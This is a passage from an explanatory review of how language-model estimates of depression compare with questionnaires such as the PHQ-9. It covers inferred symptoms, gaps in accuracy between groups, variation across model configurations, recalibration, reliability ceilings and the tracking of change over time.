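Studies of written text have the same difficulty. *Population-Level Profiling of DSM-5 Depressive Symptom Language Among Twitter Users* (2026) compared a human annotator's labels with a language model's on 150 tweets. The labels differed on 71 tweets, and the first author settled each case, agreeing with the model 47 times, with the annotator 17 times and with neither 7 times. This helps in deciding what a tweet expresses, but nobody asked the people who wrote the tweets how they were.

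### How GPT-4 fills in symptoms that nobody mentioned

People who read the same text tend to agree with each other, whether or not they are right about the writer. *Explaining GPTs' Schema of Depression* (Ganesan, Eijsbroek and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 955 of the typed accounts of depression item by item. GPT-4's scores match the PHQ-9 much more closely on these accounts than on text messages or Facebook posts. Two psychology experts also estimated each PHQ-9 item for 209 of the accounts. For these, GPT-4's totals correlated at 0.81 on average with the experts' totals and at 0.70 with the writers' own. The two experts' totals correlated at 0.83 with each other. On every symptom, GPT-4 and the experts agreed more closely with each other than with the writers.

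The gap was widest for suicidal thoughts, where GPT-4's correlation with the experts was 0.32 higher than its correlation with the writers' answers. The gap was 0.20 for worthlessness or guilt, and under 0.10 for fatigue, appetite and slowing or restlessness. A likely reason is that people report suicidal thoughts on a questionnaire more readily than they write about them, so readers see no evidence of them in the text. If so, the questionnaire is usually more reliable when it and the model disagree about this item.

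Ganesan and colleagues also compared how symptoms go together in GPT-4's estimates and in people's own answers. The patterns were similar overall, but in GPT-4's estimates suicidal thoughts were less closely tied to the other symptoms, and slowing or restlessness was more closely tied to them. GPT-4 therefore tends to add points for slowing when the rest of the text sounds depressed, and tends not to add points for suicidal thoughts unless the writer mentions them.

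These patterns matter for individual cases because people explicitly mentioned a given symptom only about a quarter of the time. Low mood came up in 96% of the paragraphs and loss of interest in 53%, but the rarest symptom came up in under 6%. When someone didn't mention a symptom, GPT-4 had to infer its score from the ones they did. The correlation with people's own answers was 0.18 lower, on average, for these inferred scores.

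A woman might write about low mood and lost interest but not about sleep or appetite. GPT-4 will tend to give higher estimates for sleep and appetite because her mood is low. If she sleeps and eats normally, each of these items could be a point or two too high, and three or four such items are enough to move a total of 8 above the cut-off. The error would come from estimating her symptoms from what is typical of depressed people. Comparing the model's scores with the questionnaire's item by item would reveal this, since they would differ on the symptoms she never mentioned.

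The finding applies to paragraphs people wrote when asked directly about depression, and the structure may differ for diaries or messages. The finding also changes with the model, as GPT-5 agreed slightly less with the writers' answers than GPT-4 did.

### People who have trouble describing their feelings

A model might be most useful for people with alexithymia, whose questionnaire scores are a poor guide to whether they are depressed. Lam and colleagues trained eight language models on transcripts of spoken Hamilton interviews. Across all 299 participants, the models' AUCs against the psychiatrist's ratings were 0.83 to 0.89, compared with 0.79 for the questionnaire, and four of the models were significantly better than the questionnaire. Among the 50 people with alexithymia, the models' AUCs were 0.79 to 0.96, compared with 0.35 for the questionnaire.

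The models were given the same interviews that were used to label participants, which is criterion contamination, so this result may not show that a model can detect what people fail to report. Lam and colleagues recommend testing on freer conversation with an independent clinical evaluation. The result could equally mean that people with alexithymia give better answers when a psychiatrist asks follow-up questions.

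Most of these people had reported symptoms on the questionnaire, scoring above its cut-off. The Hamilton scale includes sleep, appetite and fatigue, while the questionnaire mostly covers thoughts and feelings, so some of the mismatch may come from the two scales defining depression differently.

### Errors that differ between groups

The likely explanation for a disagreement also depends on who the person is. Frequent use of "I" in Facebook posts was associated with more severe depression among white Americans but not among Black Americans, so infrequent use by a Black person is not evidence against depression.

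In *When Symptoms Are Not Enough*, Zhu, Korhummel and colleagues (2026) measured accuracy by group instead of examining individual words. They gave five language models the transcripts of 555 interviews about stressful experiences and compared the models' answers with diagnoses from a structured interview, the SCID. The table shows accuracy for depression.

| Model | Men | Women | White | Non-White |
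|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 89% | 72% | 81% | 74% |
| DeepSeek | 85% | 72% | 78% | 73% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 79% | 74% | 76% | 68% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 91% | 82% | 86% | 82% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 87% | 82% | 84% | 81% |

Every model was less accurate for women than for men, and less accurate for non-White than for White participants. The gaps by race were 3 to 8 points, but with only about 120 non-White participants, each accuracy figure for them has a margin of error of about 7 points. All five models used the same transcripts, so five gaps in the same direction are weaker evidence than five independent results would be.

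The gaps may also come from differences in how common depression is in each group. If, hypothetically, 50 of the 81 participants with major depression were women, a model that flagged nobody would be 82% accurate for women and 89% for men, which is close to the gap for GPT-4.1 Mini. Sensitivity and specificity for each group would show whether a model misses depression more often in women, falsely flags them more often, or neither.

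Lin's results suggest that the direction of such errors can depend on the model and its instructions. In the DAIC interviews, women's questionnaire scores were slightly higher than men's (0.20 standard deviations, not significant). Among the 880 combinations of model and instructions, 16% reversed this difference, and 14% produced a significant difference that the questionnaire did not show. A clinic that used one of these combinations would see the model disagree with the questionnaire differently for men and women.

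### Hidden depression or a sad story?

The DepressLLM review has a case supporting each of the two common positions on these disagreements. In one, a participant scored 2 on the PHQ-9 but talked in the present tense about lying down at home a lot, crying when alone and feeling like dying. One comment was that the person seemed resigned, as though everyone lived like this. A clinician would want to see this person whatever the score, so a model that flags such a transcript is useful.

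Another participant also scored 2. When asked for a painful memory, she described the death of her son fifteen years earlier. The model estimated her score at 10, and both psychiatrists agreed that she was depressed, but they commented that distressing words are to be expected on such a subject. A woman can grieve whenever she speaks of her son and still have slept well and enjoyed her work over the past two weeks, which is the period the questionnaire covers.

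People can hide or misjudge their symptoms on a questionnaire, and a long account might reveal them. But showing that a model detects this hidden depression would require evidence from a source other than the text and the questionnaire, and neither the DepressLLM review nor the alexithymia study has such a source.

There is more direct evidence that models mistake other things for depression. In the DAIC interviews, Lin found that among people below the cut-off, those with more symptoms of post-traumatic stress were flagged by more models than their PHQ-8 scores would predict (a correlation of 0.36, and 0.23 in a second set of interviews). These people had reported their trauma symptoms on another questionnaire, so they weren't hiding distress in general. People who talked more were also flagged more often (correlations of 0.25 and 0.26), perhaps because longer transcripts contain more that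 sounds worrying. Even people with scores of 0 to 4 were flagged, on average, by 35% of the reasonably accurate model versions. The models were small by current standards, and the largest current models might do better, but this is the pattern we would expect from models that respond to sad stories.

Models can also miss depression when people describe how well they are coping. Zhu and colleagues found that the reasons GPT-4.1 Mini gave for its answers mentioned disrupted work or daily life less often when it missed a case of depression than when it recognised one. Looking for such disruption resembles the diagnostic requirement of distress or impairment, but someone can be in severe distress and still go to work. The reasons a model gives may not be the ones that produced its answer, so this finding only suggests what to check.

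When only the model gives a positive result in a general population, present evidence and the arithmetic above both suggest that the person is more likely to have written a sad story than to have depression that the questionnaire missed. But in a clinic where 40% of people are depressed, one in five such disagreements would be a missed case, which is too many to dismiss.

### A fair test

A fair test needs a structured diagnostic interview within days of both the writing and the questionnaire. The interviewer should not have seen the text or the person's answers, or know the questionnaire score, the model's estimate or whether the two disagreed. The interview should cover the same two weeks, and also bereavement, physical illness and earlier episodes, since these separate several of the six explanations. Clinicians often disagree about the same patient, so a second interviewer should see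 some of the participants.

Researchers should interview people from all four groups in the probability table, including those on whom the model and questionnaire agree. Fifty from each group would take 200 interviews. If the errors are independent and 10% of people are depressed, about 2 of the 50 people flagged by the model alone should turn out to be depressed. If the model detects depression that people fail to report, there should be many more. Finding 10 would put the share at 20%, plus or minus about 11 points, which is clearly above the 4% expected if the errors are independent. To calculate overall accuracy, the researchers would weight each group by its real size.

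A separate panel of clinicians could read only the text, also without knowing either result. If the panel sees depression and the interviewer doesn't, the text is misleading, and a better model using the same text would probably be misled too. If the panel and the interviewer both see depression and the questionnaire doesn't indicate it, the person probably under-reported. Moon and colleagues' reviewers did the panel's part, but without the interviews needed to interpret their judgments.

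Everyone should also fill in the questionnaire again a few days later. One bad morning or a misread instruction may not recur, and averaging the two totals reduces the standard error from about 2.1 points to 1.5. The people whose score agreed with the model's estimate are again essential as a comparison group. Some of the people picked because they scored far below the model's estimate will have scored too low by chance, and they will tend to score higher the second time. Without the comparison group, this rise would look like evidence that the model was right.

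Later outcomes, such as a diagnosis or a new questionnaire after three months, can add evidence. The clinicians who make the diagnosis must not know whether the model flagged the person, because a flag may lead them to make a diagnosis that then seems to confirm it. Anyone who mentions suicidal thoughts needs help at once, so researchers would have to record who received it and analyse those people separately.

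However, outcomes are a weak test for any one person because early disagreement often fades. Keller and colleagues followed a group of adolescent inpatients. Relative to the rest of the group, about 19% initially rated themselves as markedly less depressed than the clinician did, and 18% as markedly more. Four and sixteen weeks later, clinicians' ratings didn't differ significantly between these patients and the rest. Those who had rated themselves as more depressed still had higher questionnaire scores at sixteen weeks, but the initial disagreement explained only 7% of the variation in those scores.

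## Comparing disagreements across studies

Two studies of different groups of people can report the same average error even though one model is useful and the other has learned nothing.

### The same error in two samples

Here are two invented samples of 100 people each, with 25 people at each of the four PHQ-9 totals listed.

| | Clinic patients | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Totals | 3, 9, 15, 21 | 1, 5, 7, 11 |
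| Average total | 12 | 6 |
| Error from guessing the average for everyone | (9 + 3 + 3 + 9) ÷ 4 = 6 points | (5 + 1 + 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 3 points |
| Model's mean absolute error | 3 points | 3 points |
| Share of the guessing error removed | 50% | 0% |

The model halves the error among the patients, but among the students it does no better than assigning everyone a score of 6. The students' scores are so close together that any guess near the middle is nearly right.

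Whether a given error is good depends on how much scores vary in the sample. If scores follow a bell curve, guessing the mean for everyone gives an average error of about 0.8 standard deviations. Among Ash users, whose scores had a standard deviation of 6.4 points, that is about 5.1 points, and the model's error of 3.98 is roughly a fifth lower. The simulated clients in *LongCounsel-8* had lower and less varied scores. Giving all of them the same middle score produced an error of only 3.9, so a model with an error of 3.98 would be useless there.

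The spread of scores affects correlations too. Gu, Kjell and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Language Response Formats for Assessing Depression and Worry*, had 963 people type or select answers about whether they had been depressed or worried over the past two weeks. Each person answered both questions in four formats, from picking words off a list to writing a paragraph. A model that used all eight answers correlated at 0.78 with the PHQ-9, against 0.67 for the Ash model. The standard deviation of the scores was 7.56 in Gu and colleagues' sample and 6.37 among Ash users. The spread of scores that a model leaves unexplained is:

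unexplained spread = standard deviation of scores × √(1 − correlation²)

The typical prediction error is 7.56 × √(1 − 0.78²) = 4.7 points for Gu and colleagues and 6.37 × √(1 − 0.67²) = 4.7 points for Ash. The two models are therefore about equally precise, and the wider range of scores in the Gu sample is enough to explain its higher correlation. The match is approximate, because the Ash standard deviation covers all 3,953 users and the correlation covers only the 422 in the test. The Ash result is arguably more impressive, since nobody had asked those users to describe their depression.

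### Questionnaire, cut-off, share of cases and timing

An error in points also depends on the version of the questionnaire. The Ash model's reported mean absolute error was 3.98 points on the PHQ-9 and 3.76 on the PHQ-8. On the PHQ-8, the error was smaller in points but larger as a percentage of the scale (15.7% against 14.7%), and the correlation was slightly lower, at 0.64. The best text models for the transcribed DAIC interviews had errors of 3.55 and 3.85 points on the PHQ-8, so the Ash model has no clear advantage over them.

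In most groups the two versions are nearly interchangeable, because few people report thoughts of death or self-harm. Among Ash users, 60.6% reported at least some such thoughts, and the item about them added 1.13 points to the average total.

Changing the cut-off for depression can move the same model's AUC by several hundredths. The Ash model had an AUC of 0.88 at a cut-off of 10 and 0.84 at 15. DepressLLM, using transcripts of spoken memories, had 0.835 at 10 and 0.789 at 5. A difference of 0.05 between two studies with different cut-offs may therefore come from the cut-offs rather than the models.

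The share of cases has a larger effect on F1, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value. The Ash model's F1 was 0.92 at the cut-off of 10, but flagging every user would have given 0.89. If P is the share of cases, flagging everyone always gives:

F1 = 2P ÷ (1 + P)

In the DepressLLM sample, where 15% of people scored 10 or more, flagging everyone would give an F1 of 0.26. A model with an F1 of 0.60 there would improve on flagging everyone by far more than the Ash model, with its F1 of 0.92, appears to in the Ash sample.

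Studies also differ in how closely the text and the questionnaire match in time. Gu and colleagues' participants wrote their answers and filled in the questionnaires in one sitting of about 20 minutes. Ash users filled in the PHQ-9 before their first conversation, and the model used what they typed in the following seven days. The PHQ-9 covers the previous two weeks, so the label and the text cover different days. Sehgal and colleagues compared a PHQ-8, which also covers two weeks, with ChatGPT histories that averaged 244 conversations per person.

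Gu and colleagues recruited a new sample, and 122 of its members answered all the questions again after two weeks. Their two PHQ-9 totals correlated at 0.85, so a model that reproduced the first totals perfectly would correlate at only 0.85 with those collected two weeks later.

### The limit that unreliable measures set

Errors in the label put a ceiling on the correlation that any model can reach. Suppose a questionnaire total is the person's true level plus random error. Reliability is the share of the variation in totals that comes from true levels:

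reliability = variance of true levels ÷ variance of totals

The random error makes the totals more spread out, but it doesn't help them rise and fall with anything else. The same applies to the random error in a model's estimates. Both therefore lower the correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of questionnaire × reliability of model)

A true correlation can't exceed 1, so the observed one can't exceed the square root of the product of the two reliabilities.

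Gu and colleagues' highest correlation was 0.83, with the CES-D, a 20-item depression questionnaire whose reliability they put at 0.78. A model's correlation with a questionnaire can exceed the questionnaire's reliability, although they describe reliability as a theoretical upper limit. Reliability is the correlation between two equally noisy versions of the same questionnaire. If a model had no random error of its own, only the questionnaire scores would be noisy, so the limit would be √0.78 = 0.88, which is above 0.83.

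The figure of 0.78 is debatable. Gu and colleagues averaged the correlation between scores on two occasions with the average correlation between single questions and the total. A single question is much less reliable than a total of 20 questions, so including the second correlation lowers the result. Other ways of measuring reliability give different limits.

| Reliability of the CES-D | Value | Highest possible correlation | 0.83 after correction |
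|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues' average | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Same people two weeks later (the new sample) | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Internal consistency (how closely the 20 answers agree) | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.85 |

The last column divides 0.83 by the limit, a standard correction that estimates what the correlation would be with an error-free questionnaire. The lowest estimate of the questionnaire's reliability gives the highest corrected correlation, here 0.94, so the correction can make a model look better than it is. Also correcting for the model's own unreliability raises the figure further. In the new sample, the scores of a model using all eight answers correlated at 0.77 over two weeks. With 0.78 for the questionnaire, the limit would be √(0.78 × 0.77) = 0.775, and the corrected correlation would be 1.07, which is impossible.

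This shows that at least one assumption behind the formula is wrong. The formula assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated, but someone having a bad afternoon may both write gloomier answers and mark higher scores. Some people's depression will also have changed over the two weeks, which lowers the correlation between the two occasions and makes both measures look less reliable than they are. Even a sound correction would only estimate how well the model agrees with an error-free questionnaire, which doesn't exist, so a clinic that wants to replace the CES-D with the model needs the uncorrected correlation of 0.83.

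The limit on the correlation also varies between studies that use the same questionnaire. Wang and colleagues' estimate implies a standard error of 2.1 points for the PHQ-9. With that error, the PHQ-9's reliability is about 0.89 in a group whose scores vary as much as the Ash users' and 0.51 in a group with a standard deviation of 3 points, which gives limits of 0.94 and 0.71. Reliability should therefore be estimated in the same sample as the correlation.

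*Responsible Evaluation of AI for Mental Health* (Arnaout, Goel and colleagues, 2026) recommends checking whether a tool's scores stay stable over time. Half of the 135 papers it examined on language technology and mental health used only technical measures such as accuracy or F1.

Comparing the model and the questionnaire with a third measure avoids some of these problems. In Gu and colleagues' new sample of 145 people, CES-D scores estimated from a written paragraph correlated at 0.26 with sick leave for mental health over the past year, and actual CES-D scores correlated at 0.23. That difference is far too small to favour either. A high correlation with one questionnaire doesn't show that a model measures depression specifically. Across the 963 people, estimates of depression (PHQ-9) and anxiety (GAD-7) based on eight answers correlated at 0.93, while scores on the questionnaires themselves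 correlated at 0.82.

### 880 ways to rate the same interview

Lin's October 2026 study shows how much results can differ even when the people, text and label stay the same. Lin combined 11 openly available language models with five wordings of the task, four answer formats (three for rating single symptoms and one for an overall total), two ways of turning the model's probabilities into a score, and two versions of the transcript (the participant's words alone or the whole conversation). Each of the resulting 880 configurations rated all 189 spoken DAIC interviews, and a score of 10 or more counted as a positive screen. On the PHQ-8, 30% of the participants had screened positive.

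Lin then estimated the sources of variation in scores across the 330 configurations that added up symptom ratings and used the probability-weighted average of the possible answers. The choice of model accounted for 30.0% of the variation, and stable differences between participants accounted for 10.5%. Much of the rest came from combinations of factors, such as a model scoring higher with one answer format than with another. Even if every component involving the participant counts as information about the person, the total is only 31%.

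The exact shares depend on which models Lin included, some of which were very small. But when Lin left out each developer's models in turn, the choice of model still accounted for 1.9 to 6.3 times as much variation as the participants.

The 880 configurations had a median AUC of 0.75, and 540 ranked people well enough to reach at least 0.70. But two configurations picked at random from those 540 gave a participant opposite decisions 40% of the time. The maximum possible rate is about 50%, which would occur if half the configurations flagged each person. No participant received the same decision from all 880 configurations, and exactly half of them flagged one participant who scored 5 on the PHQ-8.

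The clearest example is a pair of models with nearly the same AUC. The table shows their decisions per 100 people, 30 of whom screened positive on the questionnaire.

| | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| People flagged | 24 | 80 |
| Labelled cases caught | 16 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| False alarms | 8 | 51 |
| Decisions that match the label | 78 | 48 |

Lin chose this pair because it had the widest gap, but large gaps were common. Among configurations with an AUC of at least 0.70, pairs with AUCs within 0.02 of each other differed by a median of 28 percentage points in the share they flagged.

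### Offset

Almost all of this gap comes from offset, a model's average over-rating or under-rating, which does not affect the AUC. In Lin's data, each additional point of offset raised the number of people flagged by about 13 per 100 in the middle of the range. A curve based on offset alone explained 91% of the variation in the share flagged. Part of this relationship is inevitable because both measures come from the same scores.

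Trivial choices of format and software changed the offset. In one format, A meant "not at all" and D meant "nearly every day", and reversing the letters moved the share flagged by a median of 21 percentage points and by as much as 85. Running Qwen2.5 7B as a compressed file with different software changed a median of 21% of its decisions. Two papers that name the same model may therefore have used, in effect, different instruments.

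Some studies report a measure that is sensitive to offset. *SIGMA* (2026), a system that uses the sound, video and transcripts of the extended DAIC interviews, reports the concordance correlation coefficient alongside its average error. If r is the ordinary correlation, s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the estimates and the labels, and m₁ and m₂ are their averages, then:

concordance = 2 × r × s₁ × s₂ ÷ (s₁² + s₂² + (m₁ − m₂)²)

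In the earlier invented example of 100 people, the correlation is 0.64 and the concordance is 0.63. Adding five points to every estimate leaves the correlation at 0.64 but lowers the concordance to 0.37.

### Recalibration with 40 labelled people

A clinic can correct an offset by giving the questionnaire to some of its own patients and adjusting the model's threshold. Lin simulated this 200 times, each time adjusting the thresholds with labels from 40 randomly chosen participants and testing the adjusted configurations on the others. These are the average results for configurations with an AUC of at least 0.70 among those 40 participants.

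| Adjustment | Two configurations disagree | Accuracy | Median sensitivity | Median specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (threshold of 10) | 40% | 61% | 83% | 67% |
| Subtract the offset | 18% | 75% | 39% | 92% |
| Flag the same share as the questionnaire | 20% | 75% | 56% | 84% |
| Keep at least 80% of labelled cases | 27% | 68% | 78% | 68% |

Matching the questionnaire's share of cases halved the disagreement and raised accuracy by 14 points to 75%. That is modest, since flagging nobody would have been right about 70% of these people. Subtracting the offset gave the lowest disagreement in the table but missed about six in ten cases. Low disagreement is therefore a poor goal by itself, and a clinic has to decide first how many missed cases it will accept.

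After matching, two configurations still gave different decisions for one person in five because they ranked people differently. Changing a model's threshold changes how many people it flags but not their order. In a separate comparison of this kind, Lin found that two configurations with an AUC of at least 0.70 decided differently for 18% of people. At that rate, if a service had 30 appointments for every 100 people and gave them to the highest scorers, about 9 of the 30 people on one configuration's list would be missing from the other's.

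Recalibration also can't fix a model that ranks people badly. When Ishikawa and Duke moved a model to new sets of Chinese interviews without adjusting it, its AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.67 or lower. Changing the threshold would not have changed those AUCs.

An adjustment based on one set of interviews may be wrong for another. Lin repeated the analysis on 86 new interviews from the same laboratory, in which software controlled the interviewer and produced the transcripts. The main results held up, and two configurations with an AUC of at least 0.70 again disagreed 40% of the time. But the offsets from the first interviews over-corrected, lowering the median share flagged from 51% to 23%, when 34% had screened positive. Thresholds matched to the share of cases worked better on the new interviews, flagging 37%.

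Researchers can legitimately use labels to adjust a model if they exclude the people in the test set from the adjustment. For example, *HiMA-MDD* (2026), another system for the DAIC interviews, fitted its corrections on the training interviews, tuned them on a second set and applied them to finished estimates for the test set. Error figures from a study that recalibrates this way aren't directly comparable with those from a study that applies a model unchanged, because the two studies answer different questions.

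The model may add little if the aim is only to estimate how common depression is. Forty questionnaires alone gave an uncertainty range 25 percentage points wide, and combining them with the model's ratings of everyone gave a range 27 points wide.

### Do newer models avoid the problem?

The licences for the DAIC interviews required Lin to process the data locally, which limited the study to open models of up to 21 billion parameters. The models answered without writing out any reasoning. Larger models ranked people better, and their configurations agreed more often, but even for the largest, the share of people flagged varied by tens of percentage points between configurations. Lin leaves open whether frontier models would vary as much.

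Studies of commercial models give some reason for optimism. On Kim and colleagues' transcripts of interviews with cancer patients, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the symptoms that psychiatrists had scored 2 or 3 with sensitivities of 83% to 88% and specificities of 93% to 96%. In Lin's study, by contrast, models' typical specificity ranged from 2% to 95%. However, Kim and colleagues' interviews covered the symptoms that the models had to score, which makes agreement easier.

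*Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* covers ten models, including newer ones. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro were the most accurate. Using transcripts of simulated interviews, GPT-5.1 rated 81% of depression items correctly, compared with 79% for clinicians who watched the recordings, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The study used only three simulated patients, so it can't show how many people in a clinic the model would flag.

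A total score can also be accurate when the scores for single symptoms are wrong. In *A Cautious Integration With AI in the Clinic*, a 2026 pilot study, ChatGPT scored transcripts of interviews with standardised patients, people who play a patient from a script. Its Hamilton totals agreed closely with human experts' totals, but it repeatedly over-rated insomnia and physical symptoms and sometimes added up the items incorrectly. In a group with many sleep problems or physical illnesses, this over-rating could make its totals considerably higher than the experts'.

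None of these three studies tested models across combinations of wordings, answer formats and scoring rules as Lin did, so the size of the problem in frontier models is unknown. It would take little work to measure by running a few reasonable versions of the instructions on the same transcripts and counting how many decisions change.

### Change within one person

All the figures so far concern differences between people. Someone who wants to know whether a patient is improving needs a different figure, the error in the estimated change. It depends on whether the model makes the same mistake about that person each time:

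error of a change = error of one estimate × √(2 × (1 − c))

How accurately a model measures change in a person's score depends on c, the correlation between its errors about the same people on the two dates. If each estimate has an error of 4.7 points (one standard deviation), the estimated change has an error of 6.6 points when the errors are unrelated (c = 0) and 3.0 points when they mostly persist (c = 0.8). For example, a model that always rates a man four points too high still measures his progress correctly. Two studies with the same error between people could therefore differ by a factor of two in how accurately their models track change.

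*LongCounsel-8* tested nine versions of five published methods on machine-written counselling sessions with simulated clients. All nine estimated scores for single sessions better than guessing, with errors of 2.6 to 3.3 points against 3.9. None estimated the change in score between neighbouring sessions as well as simply assuming no change, which was off by 2.5 points, compared with 2.7 for the best version.

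The comparison disadvantages the methods, because most changes were small and "no change" is a good guess for small changes. When a client's score moved by at least five points, the versions that processed one session at a time got the direction right in 72% to 84% of cases. But across the two larger datasets in the benchmark, no version detected more than 40% of the moves across the cut-off of 10, in either direction. Two-thirds of the sessions immediately before or after such a move had scores within three points of the cut-off, where a typical error is enough to put a client on the wrong side.

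The 23-question method of Lee and colleagues estimated smaller changes when it was also given the earlier sessions. For clients who had improved by about seven points, it estimated an average improvement of 2.3 points without the earlier sessions and 0.4 with them. Its average error for changes fell because most changes were small, but it missed more of the recoveries. Tracking studies should therefore report how often a model gets the direction of large changes right, as well as its average error.

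The Ash model similarly pulls its estimates toward the average of its users, so a person who improves from 24 to 4 would probably appear to have improved much less. The researchers point out that its average error is close to the five points that clinicians treat as a meaningful change, and that it needs testing on changes within individual users before it can trigger alerts.

When a service updates its model, patients' scores can also change even though their symptoms have not. If the new version scores every patient five points lower, they all appear to improve on the day of the update. Lin recommends treating the system as a new instrument, and validating it again, after any change of model, software, transcription or wording.

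The Association of American Universities describes a University of Oregon study that collected more than 22,000 typed messages from 30 girls aged 11 to 15 over a month, along with daily mood ratings. The girls used "I", "me" and "my" more on days when their own mood was lower than usual. Girls whose mood was lower than their peers' used more language about the present and future. The language linked to a girl's own low days therefore partly differed from the language linked to having a lower mood than other girls. With 30 girls this is weak evidence, and the earlier study of patients who recorded speech during treatment found almost no link between "I" and changes in symptoms.

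*Smartphones and Teen Depression* (Columbia University Irving Medical Center, 2026) reports that language models can use teenagers' smartphone text to predict depressed mood within days. The models' accuracy can't be compared with the figures for the PHQ-9, because a low mood lasting a day is a different target from a questionnaire total covering two weeks.

A third task is predicting change from a single text. Across two studies, 467 participants wrote short answers about subjects such as their mood, motivation and sleep, and filled in the PHQ-9. Neuroscience News reports that the sentiment of these answers predicted later changes in depression when people or ChatGPT rated it, but not when LIWC scored it by counting words. This suggests that a text contains some information about how a person's depression will change, but it doesn't show that comparing two texts written months apart would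 measure the change between them.

### An order of checks for comparing two studies

The first three checks establish whether the figures can be compared at all, and the others put them on a common footing.

1. Check whether the words were written or spoken, and whether anyone had asked about symptoms. If the studies differ here, a gap in accuracy may come entirely from the text.
2. Check that both used the same questionnaire and cut-off. If one used the PHQ-8 and the other the PHQ-9, look for results on the shared eight items.
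3. Compare the dates of the text with the period that the questionnaire covers.
4. Divide each mean absolute error by the error from guessing the average for everyone. If a paper doesn't report that error, use 0.8 times the standard deviation of the scores as an estimate.
5. Convert each correlation into the unexplained spread in points.
6. Compare each F1 and positive predictive value with the result of flagging everyone.
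7. Compare the share of people flagged with the share of labelled cases. If they differ widely, look for an offset, and check whether either study adjusted its threshold and on whose labels.
8. Find out how many models and prompts each study tried, and how much the decisions changed between them.
9. Compare uncorrected correlations first. Use a corrected one only if the reliability comes from the same sample and the paper explains how the researchers calculated it.
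10. For claims about tracking, set these figures aside and look for repeated questionnaires from the same people, the error of the estimated change, and the error from assuming no change.
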